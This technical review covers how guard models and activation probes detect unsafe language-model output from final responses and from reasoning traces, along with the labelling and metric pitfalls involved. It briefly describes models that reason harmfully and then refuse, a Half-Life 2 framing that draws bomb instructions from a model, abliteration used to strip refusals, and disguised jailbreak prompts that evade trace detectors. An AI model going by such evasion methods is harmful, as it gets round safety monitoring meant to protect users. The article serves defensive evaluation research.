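# Detecting Unsafe Language Model Outputs from Final Responses and from Intermediate Reasoning

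## The parts of a model's output and the detectors that read them

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Since OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, many models write at length before they answer. They restate the request, try an approach, check it, and sometimes abandon it. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the answer that follows is the final response. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2025), an early safety study of such models, writes the whole output as y = y_CoT ⊕ y_ans, the trace joined to the answer. Either part can contain harmful material.

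Companies that serve models often run a second system beside the source model (the model whose output needs checking). This system is commonly a guard model, a separate language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes two tasks for guard models. In prompt moderation, the guard labels the user's request alone; in response moderation, it labels the model's reply, with the request as context. Providers use the labels to enforce their policies while a model is running, and researchers use them to score attacks. For reasoning models, *Reasoning Shield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a third task, which is to predict a risk label from the query and the reasoning trace, without the answer.

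A fair amount of recent work claims that examining a model's reasoning catches harm that examining its final answer misses. Whether such a claim means anything depends on which text the detector read and which label it was meant to predict, and papers are often imprecise about both.

### One request from prompt to refusal

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for guard models, gives the example of a user who asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model's reasoning trace describes ways to conceal it, but the model declines to help in its final response. Someone who saw only the response would count the exchange as a success. The benchmark judges each part separately, labeling the prompt and the trace unsafe and the response safe.

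It also controls a guard model's input for each judgment. The guard gets the prompt alone for the first, the prompt and the trace for the second, and the prompt and the final response for the third, so it never gets the trace and the final response together.

Other detectors read the question, the reasoning trace and the answer together. *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents one for models that take images as well as text. In its motivating example, a model's trace explains how to bypass the lock on an electrical distribution box, but its answer advises the user to contact a professional. Guards given only the question and answer tend to classify this exchange as safe. A detector given all three texts might flag it because of the trace or because of the question, and its score alone doesn't show which.

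The same trace label can also occur with different response labels. Wu and colleagues sent a request about evading drug detection to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and to a copy edited to suppress refusals (a procedure called abliteration). Both models wrote unsafe traces, but the original refused the request and the edited copy complied.

### The four combinations

Two labels per output give four possible outcomes. Jiang and colleagues counted these outcomes for seven models in the DeepSeek-R1 series, using StrongREJECT, a set of requests that violate usage policies, and WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts that disguise such requests. Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Answers*, did the same on StrongREJECT for a single 7-billion-parameter model from that series.

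| Trace and response | Jiang and colleagues, StrongREJECT | Jiang and colleagues, WildJailbreak | Yun and colleagues, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 41.1% | 49.0% | 21.4% (remainder) |
| Unsafe trace, safe response | 22.4% | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Safe trace, unsafe response | 1.7% | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| Both unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% | 52.1% |

On StrongREJECT, between a fifth and a quarter of outputs pair harmful reasoning with an acceptable answer, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the models' ability to reflect and correct themselves partway through. The reverse case, a harmless trace before a harmful answer, is rare there. It is more common on WildJailbreak, where it accounts for 6.5% of outputs and about 15% of unsafe responses. A detector that reads only the traces would miss that 15% even if it judged every trace correctly. Perhaps a well-disguised request lets a model reason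 harmlessly towards a harmful answer, but the counts alone are not enough to confirm this.

Automated judges labelled the outputs in both studies, Llama Guard in the first and GPT-4o in the second. Yun and colleagues compared GPT-4o with five human annotators and found it right on 90% of answers but only 85% of traces. A cell of 1.3% is much smaller than that error rate, so it supports little more than the claim that such cases are rare. The models are also small or date from early 2025, and current ones may not show the same split.

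Overall rates can hide disagreement between trace and response labels. Across the 5,000 outputs in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, 46% of traces and 45% of responses are unsafe. These rates could be this close even if the two labels disagreed on many outputs.

When a model's trace is unsafe but its answer is a refusal, how much the trace matters depends on who reads it. If nobody outside the provider does, the refusal may have prevented the harm. If the trace goes to the user, or to another automated system that acts on it, the harmful content reaches them despite the refusal. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* takes this view of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It tells developers not to show the raw trace to end users because it might contain harmful content.

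### When each signal arrives, and who can read it

A detector can read the response text, the trace text, or the source model's activations, which are the internal numerical states the model computes at every token. A response-level detector reads the final response, usually with the prompt. A reasoning-level detector reads the trace or the activations computed while the model is reasoning.

The usual detector for activations is an activation probe, a small classifier that takes those internal numbers as input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which a logistic regression or a small neural network computes a score from each token's hidden states at one layer near the middle of the model. If the score exceeds a threshold, the provider can apply a mitigation instead of letting the model continue writing. A probe is cheaper than running a second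 language model over every request because it reuses computation that the source model performs anyway.

Scoring output early makes it possible to stop generation before the model writes the harmful part. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) does this with linear probes that score the output as it streams. One flag blocks everything after it, so a false alarm would cut off a harmless answer. To reduce this risk, the method averages scores over consecutive tokens, so that a single token with an unusually high activation cannot trigger a block by itself. Instead of stopping generation, *TRACE* (2026), a detection method with the same name as the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, edits the activations to steer the model away from harmful output.

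A detector that reads activations can start as soon as the model has processed the prompt. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a single linear direction separates harmful from benign prompts in 12 models, and that the check takes about 4 milliseconds. This classifies only the request, and a model may well refuse a harmful request. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) trained a linear probe on activations from the reasoning stage to predict whether the final response would be unsafe. The probe beat every text-based method they tried, and it also performed strongly when it saw only early segments of the trace. The probe's prediction is about a response the model has not yet written, whereas a guard model that reads the same trace labels the trace itself.

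Not everyone can use every signal.

| Signal | First available | Provider | Customer of a closed model | Holder of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Once the model processes the prompt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trace text | While the model reasons | Yes | Usually a summary or nothing | Yes |
| Response text | After the reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle row has changed quickly. In 2025, Li and colleagues wrote that almost all providers exposed reasoning traces to the public. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, but the later Claude 4 models returned summaries. Even full traces could have gaps. In an earlier version of that document, Anthropic suggested that developers tell users that some reasoning "has been automatically encrypted for safety reasons".

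The largest providers of closed models now withhold the reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning that they can send back but cannot read. Anthropic says this is to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes much the same arrangement, with summaries on request, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason. Google's *Gemini thinking* also lists an encrypted signature and an optional summary.

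For detection, a summary of the reasoning is a poor substitute for the raw trace. Another model writes the summary, and OpenAI says that the summarizer in its products reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content from being shown. A customer who runs a detector over these summaries is searching text from which the summarizer has already removed what the detector looks for, so a low flag rate would be weak evidence about the underlying reasoning. Outside researchers who want raw traces mostly have to use open-weight models, and they can only assume that their results apply to closed models.

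### Reading reasoning, and reasoning before a verdict

The word "reasoning" is used to describe two different kinds of system. A reasoning-level detector reads the source model's reasoning trace, while a guard that reasons writes its own reasoning before giving a verdict and might not read the source model's trace.

*GuardReasoner* (2025) is the standard example of a guard that reasons. Earlier guard models output only a label, while this one also outputs the steps that led to it. It still takes the usual prompt and response as input. The 8-billion-parameter version has a weighted average score of 81.09 over six benchmarks. According to a comparison by Wu and colleagues, at least four of those (ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, Aegis and the WildGuard test set) contain no trace labels. The average is therefore weak evidence of how well the guard would do on traces.

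Some detectors read a model's reasoning without writing any of their own. Llama Guard, which Jiang and colleagues ran on traces to fill in the table of combinations, returns only a short label. The probe that Chan and colleagues trained reads activations from the reasoning stage and produces no text. The models that Li and colleagues trained do both, reading a trace and writing a stepwise analysis of its risks. GuardTrace-VL is hard to classify because Xiang and colleagues call it a "non-reasoning classifier", yet it outputs an analysis with its judgment.

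| | Gives a verdict directly | Writes its own reasoning or analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the final response | Llama Guard on responses | *GuardReasoner* |
| Reads the source model's reasoning | Llama Guard on traces; the probe by Chan and colleagues | The models by Li and colleagues |

Surveys sometimes conflate detectors that reason with detectors that read another model's reasoning. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), for example, has a category of "reasoning-based guard models" and argues that they can better moderate other models' reasoning because they deliberate first. That may be true, but it needs to be tested by giving the same reasoning traces to guards that deliberate and guards that don't.

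Evidence about whether a guard should reason does not show whether it should read the source model's reasoning trace. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) trained the same base model in two ways and found that predicting the verdict directly worked as well as GuardReasoner's recipe of reasoning first. Resampling the guard's reasoning almost never changed its verdict. If these results hold up, they are a good argument against having guards reason before giving a verdict.

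### The basic measures

Suppose a detector flags an output exactly when the trace is unsafe, in perfect agreement with the trace labels, and someone uses it to find unsafe responses. The StrongREJECT figures from Jiang and colleagues show how it would do. For every 1,000 outputs:

| | Response unsafe | Response safe |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 348 | 224 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 411 |

This is a confusion matrix, and four common measures come straight out of it.

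- Recall is the share of unsafe items that the detector flags: 348 / (348 + 17) = 95.3%.
- The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of safe items that it flags: 224 / (224 + 411) = 35.3%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe: 348 / (348 + 224) = 60.8%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 74.3%.

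The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so high recall cannot fully make up for poor precision. F1 also doesn't count the 411 safe outputs that the detector correctly did not flag.

When the same detector is scored on the same outputs against the trace labels, its F1 is 100%, because by construction it classifies every output correctly. The 224 "false alarms" are unsafe traces followed by responses that were not unsafe. The same detector can therefore have an F1 of 74% or 100% depending on the label, so a paper that reports either figure needs to name the label it used. The next section covers where labels come from.

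Most detectors score each item and flag those that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more unsafe items but raises more false alarms. Each threshold gives one operating point, a pair of recall and false-alarm rate. Plotting recall against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

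AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would deploy. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* cites a deployed classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that catches only 30% of unsafe items at a threshold that flags 1% of safe ones. For the same reason, a detector with a higher AUROC can do worse than another at a low false-alarm rate. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting a guard reason before its verdict generally raised AUROC, but the guard without reasoning did better when the permitted false-alarm rate was below 1%.

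The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same range of thresholds, and the area under it is the AUPRC. The curve shows how the share of flagged items that are unsafe changes with the share of unsafe items the detector flags. Random scoring gives an AUPRC of about the prevalence, which is the share of test items that are unsafe. An AUPRC of 0.6 is therefore strong on a test set where 5% of items are unsafe but poor on one where half are.

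## Deciding what counts as unsafe and labelling it

A detector can judge whether the response is unsafe, judge whether the trace is unsafe, or predict from the trace whether the response will be unsafe. The last two tasks take the same input, so people often confuse them, but they need different labels.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 150 are unsafe in both the reasoning trace and the final response, 80 only in the trace, 20 only in the response, and 750 in neither. That makes 230 unsafe traces and 170 unsafe responses. The table compares a detector that flags exactly the unsafe traces with one that flags exactly the unsafe responses.

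| Label used for scoring | Perfect trace detector | Perfect response detector |
|---|---|---|
| Trace unsafe | 100% recall, no false alarms | 65.2% recall, 2.6% false alarms, 88.2% precision |
| Response unsafe | 88.2% recall, 9.6% false alarms, 65.2% precision | 100% recall, no false alarms |
| Either part unsafe | 92.0% recall, no false alarms | 68.0% recall, no false alarms |

No detector can both classify traces and predict unsafe responses perfectly, because the first task requires flagging the 80 cases where only the trace is unsafe and the second requires letting them through. A detector that predicts unsafe responses well will therefore score poorly when tested against trace labels.

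If an output is labelled unsafe when either part is unsafe, the trace detector looks far better than the response detector, but only because the example has four times as many trace-only cases as response-only cases. Yun and colleagues use this kind of target when they train models to be safer, giving each output the lower of its two safety scores.

The 20 response-only cases are the hardest for any method that reads the trace. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) call these cases "escapes" and call an unsafe trace with a safe answer a "leak". In one escape, a user asks for recipes that could exist in the video game Half-Life 2. The model's trace discusses the game's setting and sorts possible items into categories, and its answer then gives instructions for a Molotov cocktail and a pipe bomb. A judge could fairly call that trace harmless, but a predictor would have to recognise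 that it was leading to an unsafe answer.

Papers also use "reasoning safety" in another sense. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) uses it to mean that the reasoning is sound and not wastefully long. By this definition, a trace can count as safe and still lead to a harmful answer.

### Discussing harm and helping with it

A model can hardly reason about a dangerous request without mentioning dangerous things, so whoever writes the labelling rules has to decide when discussion becomes help. A strict rule and a lenient one can give opposite labels to the same reasoning trace.

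*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) counts text as harmful if it provides information that enables the harmful request, even if the model presents it as hypothetical, educational or part of a novel. The guidelines still allow a model to recognise what a request involves. For example, saying that reaching an admin panel would probably require bypassing authentication counts as inferring the user's intent, whereas explaining how to bypass the login screen counts as harmful content.

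Some labels in the literature don't follow this distinction. Li, Hou and colleagues present as one of their leaks a trace responding to a request about injuring a child and making it look like an accident. The passage they quote includes a plan to explain why this is illegal and a question about whether props could simulate the event without hurting anyone. A judge who asks whether the text helps someone cause the injury might well label it safe. Detectors also have trouble with this distinction. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard model, reports in its error analysis that the model sometimes treated mentioning a sensitive subject as endorsing harm.

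### Graded harm and where to cut it

Many studies use only the labels safe and unsafe. A graded scale keeps more information, but someone still has to choose a cut-off before computing recall or a false-alarm rate.

Li, Hou and colleagues have two language models grade each trace and each response from 1 to 5 on twenty principles, such as physical harm and privacy, and then average the two scores for each principle. They label a text unsafe if its average on any principle is at least 4. If one model gives a text a 5 on a principle and the other gives it a 2, the average is 3.5, so the text counts as safe unless it averages at least 4 on another principle.

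With this cut-off, leaks make up between 0.02% and 3.05% of outputs across 15 models, each tested on about 41,000 prompts, and only two models exceed 1%. The rate for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is 0.84%, whereas Yun and colleagues found an unsafe trace and a safe answer in 25.2% of the same model's outputs on StrongREJECT. We can't tell how much of this thirtyfold gap comes from the cut-off, because the prompts, judges and definitions of unsafe also differ, and a leak rate is hard to interpret without knowing all three.

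Different aspects of harm can also be graded separately. Gao and colleagues give each answer a risk level from 0 to 3 for how much harm it could do, and an execution level from 0 to 3 for how feasible it would be to carry out. In their results, answers to more dangerous queries were harder to act on, but more of them got the highest risk level, a pattern that a single unsafe label would have hidden.

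### HarmThoughts and labels for single sentences

A reasoning trace can run to dozens of sentences, of which only a few may be harmful. A whole-trace label gives them all a single grade, which in *Reasoning Shield* can be safe, harmful or in between. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead labels every sentence by its role in the reasoning. It covers 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces by four open models, all taken from the *Reasoning Shield* training data and already labelled harmful or partly harmful.

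Each sentence gets one of 16 labels. Ten are for harmful reasoning, which includes setting aside a refusal, justifying compliance, doing the harmful task and concealing it. Three are for reasoning that preserves safety, such as acknowledging a risk, and three are neutral. About 69% of sentences count as harmful, but not all of them give actionable help. Sentences that supply harmful knowledge make up 39% of the dataset, and another 14% only announce the steps or categories that the model will cover.

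A sentence's label can depend on what the model does later. "This activity is illegal" counts as acknowledging a risk if the model goes on to refuse, but as performative safety if it goes on to comply. The annotator can read the whole trace, but a detector that scores each sentence as the model writes it has only the text so far, so some of its errors will come from not having the rest of the trace.

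Whole-trace and sentence labels can also rank two traces differently. Kakkar and colleagues found seven queries on which two models got different overall scores. In two of these, the model with the safer score had the larger share of harmful sentences (62.5% against 41.7% in one case). They present this as evidence that safe outputs can mask unsafe reasoning. However, their overall scores appear to be the original trace labels, since 785 harmful traces at 1.0 and 233 partly harmful ones at 0.5 add up to the 901.5 they report. If so, the two cases show only that the severity of a trace is distinct from its share of harmful sentences.

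The study's main finding is that detectors do much worse with finer labels. Methods that read the source model's activations reach a macro F1 (the average of each label's F1, weighted equally) of roughly 0.70 to over 0.85 when the only labels are harmful and safe, but about 0.25 to 0.50 with all 16 labels. On the 16 labels, the best off-the-shelf language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reaches 0.56, and a small Llama model fine-tuned on the dataset reaches 0.64.

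Part of this drop comes from using macro F1, which weights all labels equally. The label for setting aside a refusal applies to only 0.5% of sentences but counts as much as the most common label. A linear probe's first choice is right for 62% to 67% of sentences, and the right label is among its top five for about 97%. Still, a detector with a good binary score may not be able to identify what a step is doing. The dataset also has no traces that are safe throughout, so researchers can't use it to measure how often a detector would flag a safe trace.

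### SafeRBench and labels for stretches of reasoning

Gao and colleagues label larger units. They ran 19 reasoning models on 1,128 harmful queries, balanced across six categories and three levels of risk. GPT-4o then split each reasoning trace into chunks with a single function and gave each chunk one of six labels. Besides harmful content, the labels include inferring the user's intent, flagging a violated norm and converting the request into a safe task.

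Risk density, calculated from these labels, is the share of tokens in a trace that belong to harmful chunks. It averages 23% for the largest DeepSeek-R1 model and under 2% for Qwen3-32B.

Risk density has a rank correlation of about 0.92 with the risk level of the answers, which Gao and colleagues take to mean that the trace strongly predicts safety. Because the correlation is across models, it shows that models with more harmful reasoning also tend to give more harmful answers, but not that a detector could tell which of one model's traces will end in a harmful answer. GPT-4o also appears to have graded both the traces and the answers, so any quirk in its grading would affect both measures.

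SafeRBench also compares Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made answers riskier for the smallest model, safer for mid-sized models, and riskier for the largest, which has 235 billion parameters. Since all its queries are harmful, SafeRBench, like HarmThoughts, provides little evidence about false alarms in ordinary use.

### How far judges agree

People assigned only a small share of the labels described so far. In HarmThoughts, eight annotators labelled 691 sentences from 13 traces, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full dataset for $22.38. The published check on Claude's labels compares how often each label occurs in the two sets. The frequencies match closely, but they would also match if Claude had applied each label at the right rate to the wrong sentences.

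A better check is to have two judges label the same items and count how often they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading when most items are safe, because two judges who call nearly everything safe will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for more than two annotators.

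In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), a paper on training safer reasoning models, Llama Guard and a judge based on DeepSeek both labelled 400 responses.

| | DeepSeek judge: unsafe | DeepSeek judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard: unsafe | 36 | 26 |
| Llama Guard: safe | 13 | 325 |

The two judges give the same label to 361 responses, or 90.25%. Llama Guard labels 15.5% of responses unsafe and the DeepSeek judge labels 12.25% unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.155 × 0.1225 + 0.845 × 0.8775, or about 76%, and kappa is 0.59. Of the 62 responses that Llama Guard labels unsafe, the DeepSeek judge labels 26 (42%) safe. This is a large disagreement, and it matters for recall, which is calculated only over responses labelled unsafe.

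Kappa depends on how common unsafe items are as well as on the judges. Suppose two judges each catch 90% of unsafe items and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, and make their mistakes independently. If half the items are unsafe, they agree on 86% and kappa is 0.72. If 5% are unsafe, they agree on 90% but kappa falls to 0.41, even though the judges are just as accurate on each kind of item. So kappa will usually be higher on a balanced sample than on real traffic, and comparing kappas between datasets is risky.

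Kappa is more informative within a single study. Li, Hou and colleagues had three people and their two model judges grade the same 80 texts on all twenty principles, then applied the unsafe cut-off.

| Average kappa between | Traces | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| A person and a model | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Two models | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Every kind of pair agrees less on traces than on responses. In the comparison by Yun and colleagues, all six automatic judges, including GPT-4o, were also less accurate on traces. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy fell the most, from 87% to 63%. The study's five annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.61, so the human labels were uncertain too. A detector may therefore score worse on traces partly because the labels are worse.

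Models may look like better judges than people in the table just because they apply a written rubric more uniformly, including where the rubric is wrong.

What annotators are asked also matters. Gao and colleagues report 98.9% agreement between GPT-4o and people on the risk level of answers, but the people only had to say which of two texts was worse. That is easier than assigning a risk level, and it doesn't test where the boundary between two levels should be. A more direct test of the chunk labels, on 200 traces, found a kappa of 0.845 between GPT-4o and expert annotators. This is good evidence for the chunk labels, but not for the boundaries between the risk levels of answers.

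### Shared errors

Majority voting is a common way to improve labels. If three judges are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right 85% of the time. Language models trained on similar text, or on each other's outputs, are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes.

This becomes a bigger problem when the judge resembles the detector under test. In the extreme case, someone labels a test set with Llama Guard and then evaluates Llama Guard on it, so the detector gets a perfect score however good or bad its judgments are. A weaker version occurs when the judge and the detector come from the same model family. *TRACE*, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, uses a Qwen model as one of three voting annotators and tests Qwen3Guard. This doesn't prove that Qwen3Guard's result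 is inflated, but a judge unrelated to any of the tested guards would be safer for comparing it with guards from other families.

Training on a judge's labels has a similar effect. The Llama model that reached 0.64 on HarmThoughts was trained and tested on Claude's labels, so some of its lead over models not trained on those labels is probably skill at predicting Claude's labels. A guard can also gain an advantage from being trained under the same policy as the test labels. If that policy counts a fictional framing as harmful, the guard will beat one trained under a more permissive rule, even if both apply their own rules equally well.

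A second judge can show how much a result depends on the first. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, there were 252 cases in which Llama Guard labelled the response unsafe before training and safe afterwards. The DeepSeek judge labelled 246 of the new responses safe, but it also labelled 100 of the corresponding original responses safe, so it confirmed the change from unsafe to safe in only 146 cases.

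### What label errors do to a score

Wrong labels distort a detector's measured performance most when harmful items are rare. Suppose a test set has 36 harmful items in 1,000, and the judge labels these correctly but also labels 2% of the 964 safe items as harmful. That adds about 19 false labels, so roughly a third of the 55 items labelled harmful are actually safe. A perfect detector would flag only the 36 real ones and get a measured recall of 65%, while a detector that copied the judge's mistakes would get 100%. If half of the 1,000 items were harmful, the same error rate would add only 10 false labels to 500 real ones, and the perfect detector's measured recall would be 98%.

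Harmful items mislabelled as safe limit how low a false-alarm rate anyone can measure. If the judge also missed 4 of the 36 harmful items, a perfect detector would flag those 4 and appear to have a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. A claimed rate of 0.1% on such a test set would depend more on the labels than on the detector. The leak rates well below 1% that Li, Hou and colleagues report are just as sensitive to labelling errors, so their finding that escapes outnumber leaks in six of 15 models deserves little weight.

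Random label errors shrink the measured difference between two detectors and can hide a real gain. If a judge flips each label with probability ε, a detector with true accuracy a has an expected measured accuracy of ε + a(1 − 2ε). The expected difference between two detectors is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so with 10% of labels flipped, a real lead of 5 points looks like 4. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for models that take images and text, uses the same argument for a gap it measures. It adds that errors related to the detector's score could make a gap larger. A judge that shares one detector's errors, for example, can produce a measured gain that doesn't exist.

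Noise in training labels is less of a problem than noise in test labels, because a model can average over many examples. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* found that a small guard lost only about 0.8 points of F1 for every 10% of training labels corrupted at random. Test sets still need accurate labels, because each wrong label marks a correct verdict as a mistake.

Some researchers respond by relabelling existing data. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combines 32,460 items from nine datasets and relabels them using several language models, with people settling disagreements. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) takes a riskier approach, in which the guard's developers re-examined 1,420 of its failures on their benchmark. They judged the benchmark wrong in 77% of the cases that the guard had labelled safe and the benchmark had labelled harmful.

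They may be right about most of these, and they report the scores both with and without the correction. But re-examining only the failures can hardly lower a guard's score, because it removes label errors that counted against the guard and leaves those that hid its mistakes. It would be fairer to have people re-judge a random sample of all the items, including those where the guard and the label agreed, without seeing the guard's verdicts.

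## Detecting harm from the final response

Most response-level detectors are generative guards, language models fine-tuned to write their verdict as text. Llama Guard established this approach in 2023, and WildGuard added a separate label for refusals in 2024. Researchers now use both mainly as baselines. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a more recent family in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

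### From a conversation to a score

Checking one response with a guard like Qwen3Guard takes four steps.

1. The provider's software assembles a single input text. It contains a description of the task, a policy that defines categories of harm, the conversation, and the format for the verdict.
2. The guard processes this text and computes a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next.
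3. The software picks a token, usually the one with the highest logit, adds it to the text and repeats until the verdict is complete. Qwen3Guard writes a severity (safe, controversial or unsafe), a category of harm and, for responses, whether the model refused.
4. The software extracts the labels from this text. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark that uses the largest Qwen3Guard, does this by pattern matching.

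The last step can fail because a language model doesn't always follow the format. The software that Mozilla.ai documents in *qwen3 guard* treats a response as invalid if it cannot find a severity in the verdict. Evaluators should report how often this happens, since counting every failure as a flag can raise both recall and the false-alarm rate.

A written verdict gives only one operating point. To get a score, an evaluator can read the logits at the position where the verdict goes. The probability of each token is the exponential of its logit divided by a sum over the whole vocabulary. This sum is the same for every token, so it cancels out of the log-odds:

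s = log(P(unsafe) / P(safe)) = z_unsafe − z_safe

Suppose the logit is 1.2 for "unsafe" and 2.7 for "safe". The score is 1.2 − 2.7 = −1.5, which corresponds to an 18% probability of "unsafe" if these are the only two options. The guard would write "safe", but a provider that flags every response that scores above −2 would still catch this one. If a label spans several tokens, its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

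Qwen3Guard's third verdict, "controversial", allows a cruder adjustment of strictness. Strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. To label the training data, the Qwen team trained a stricter model and a more permissive one by varying the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, then marked an item controversial when the two disagreed. The category therefore covers items near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a small change in threshold would change the verdict.

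Which mode scores higher depends on the policy used to label the test data. When the largest Qwen3Guard model classifies prompts, strict mode has an F1 of 91.4 on the Aegis benchmark and loose mode has 76.0. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, loose mode scores higher, at 81.3 against 68.8. The modes differ less when the model classifies responses, by at most 1.6 points on six of seven English benchmarks and by 6.3 points on the other.

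The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calculates its averages using whichever mode did better on each benchmark, which nobody can know without the test labels. Using one mode throughout lowers the average for prompts from 90.0 to about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of an older guard, PolyGuard. For responses, the average only falls from 83.9 to 83.6 in strict mode, still well above WildGuard's 79.9, so the claim that Qwen3Guard leads on responses doesn't depend on switching modes.

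### Encoder classifiers

An encoder classifier processes its input once and outputs a score for each label, without generating text. A recent example is GLiGuard, which has 0.3 billion parameters. Its input is a schema followed by the text to be checked. The schema lists each task and its possible labels, with a marker token before every label. Every token can attend to every other token, so the hidden state at each marker depends on both the label and the text. A small network then turns each marker's hidden state into a logit.

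The difference between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe" is again a log-odds score, so evaluators can apply a threshold as with a generative guard. But GLiGuard's final verdict also depends on fixed rules. Any predicted category of harm changes a safe verdict to unsafe, and a predicted refusal changes an unsafe verdict to safe. The category rule raised F1 by 2.1 points on HarmBench but lowered it on the other three response benchmarks, leaving the average unchanged. The refusal rule could mark a response as safe when the response opens with a refusal and then complies, a problem discussed in the section on misleading cues.

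*GLiGuard* reports these F1 scores for responses:

| Guard | Parameters | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 91.0 | 84.5 | 81.1 | 74.3 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 87.2 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 82.4 |

The averages are close, but GLiGuard scores much higher on SafeRLHF and much lower on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous. A provider worried about false alarms would care more about the XSTest result than the average.

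The table may also mix two measures. *GLiGuard* describes its scores as macro-averaged F1, but WildGuard's four scores are the same as those in *GuardReasoner*, which calculates F1 for harmful items only. If GLiGuard's own scores average the F1 for harmful and safe items, they cannot be compared with the other rows.

GLiGuard's speed advantage is clearer. On a single A100 GPU, it took 26 milliseconds for a 64-token input and 73 for a 1,024-token input, while the largest Qwen3Guard took 426 and 486. Qwen3Guard probably spends most of that time writing out its verdict. ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, needed only 85 milliseconds for the shorter input because it writes a single word. Anyone who needs only a log-odds score from a generative guard can compute it without generating the full verdict, which should avoid much of the delay.

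Generative guards are in principle easier to adapt because a provider can write a new policy into the input. GLiGuard's schema also lets users choose among the tasks it was trained on, but the GLiGuard paper leaves testing with other schemas to future work.

### Whether a guard should reason first

GuardReasoner trained models to work through a case before judging it, which was expected to help with hard or disguised cases. GPT-4o received about 127,000 existing examples with their correct labels and wrote the steps leading to each label. GuardReasoner fine-tuned Llama models on these steps, sampled several answers per example from them, and kept the examples that had both right and wrong answers. It then trained the models to prefer the right answers, giving more weight to examples with more wrong ones.

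The 8-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner has a weighted average F1 of 81.2 on five response benchmarks, against 78.7 for the best earlier open guard tested. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the guards also differ in base models and training data. The ablation in *GuardReasoner* isolates it better by training the same base models on labels alone, and its results for responses are much less striking than the headline scores.

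| Response F1 by model size | Labels only | With reasoning | With reasoning and hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77.99 | 78.46 | 79.78 |
| 3 billion | 66.78 | 79.30 | 80.75 |
| 8 billion | 79.75 | 80.03 | 80.97 |

Reasoning raised F1 by less than half a point for the smallest and largest models. The middle model gained 12.5 points, but that figure may be unreliable because there seems to be a problem with the labels-only baseline. The baseline was trained on all four source datasets, yet it scored 7 points lower than a labels-only version trained on just one of them, which scored 74.2.

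*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, the 2026 paper that introduced a small encoder called LeanGuard, repeated this test more carefully. It fine-tuned two versions of a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters on GuardReasoner's training examples. One version wrote its reasoning before the verdict, and the other wrote only the verdict. Both used the same data, optimizer and schedule, with three training runs each. Average F1 over prompt harm, response harm and refusal detection was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without.

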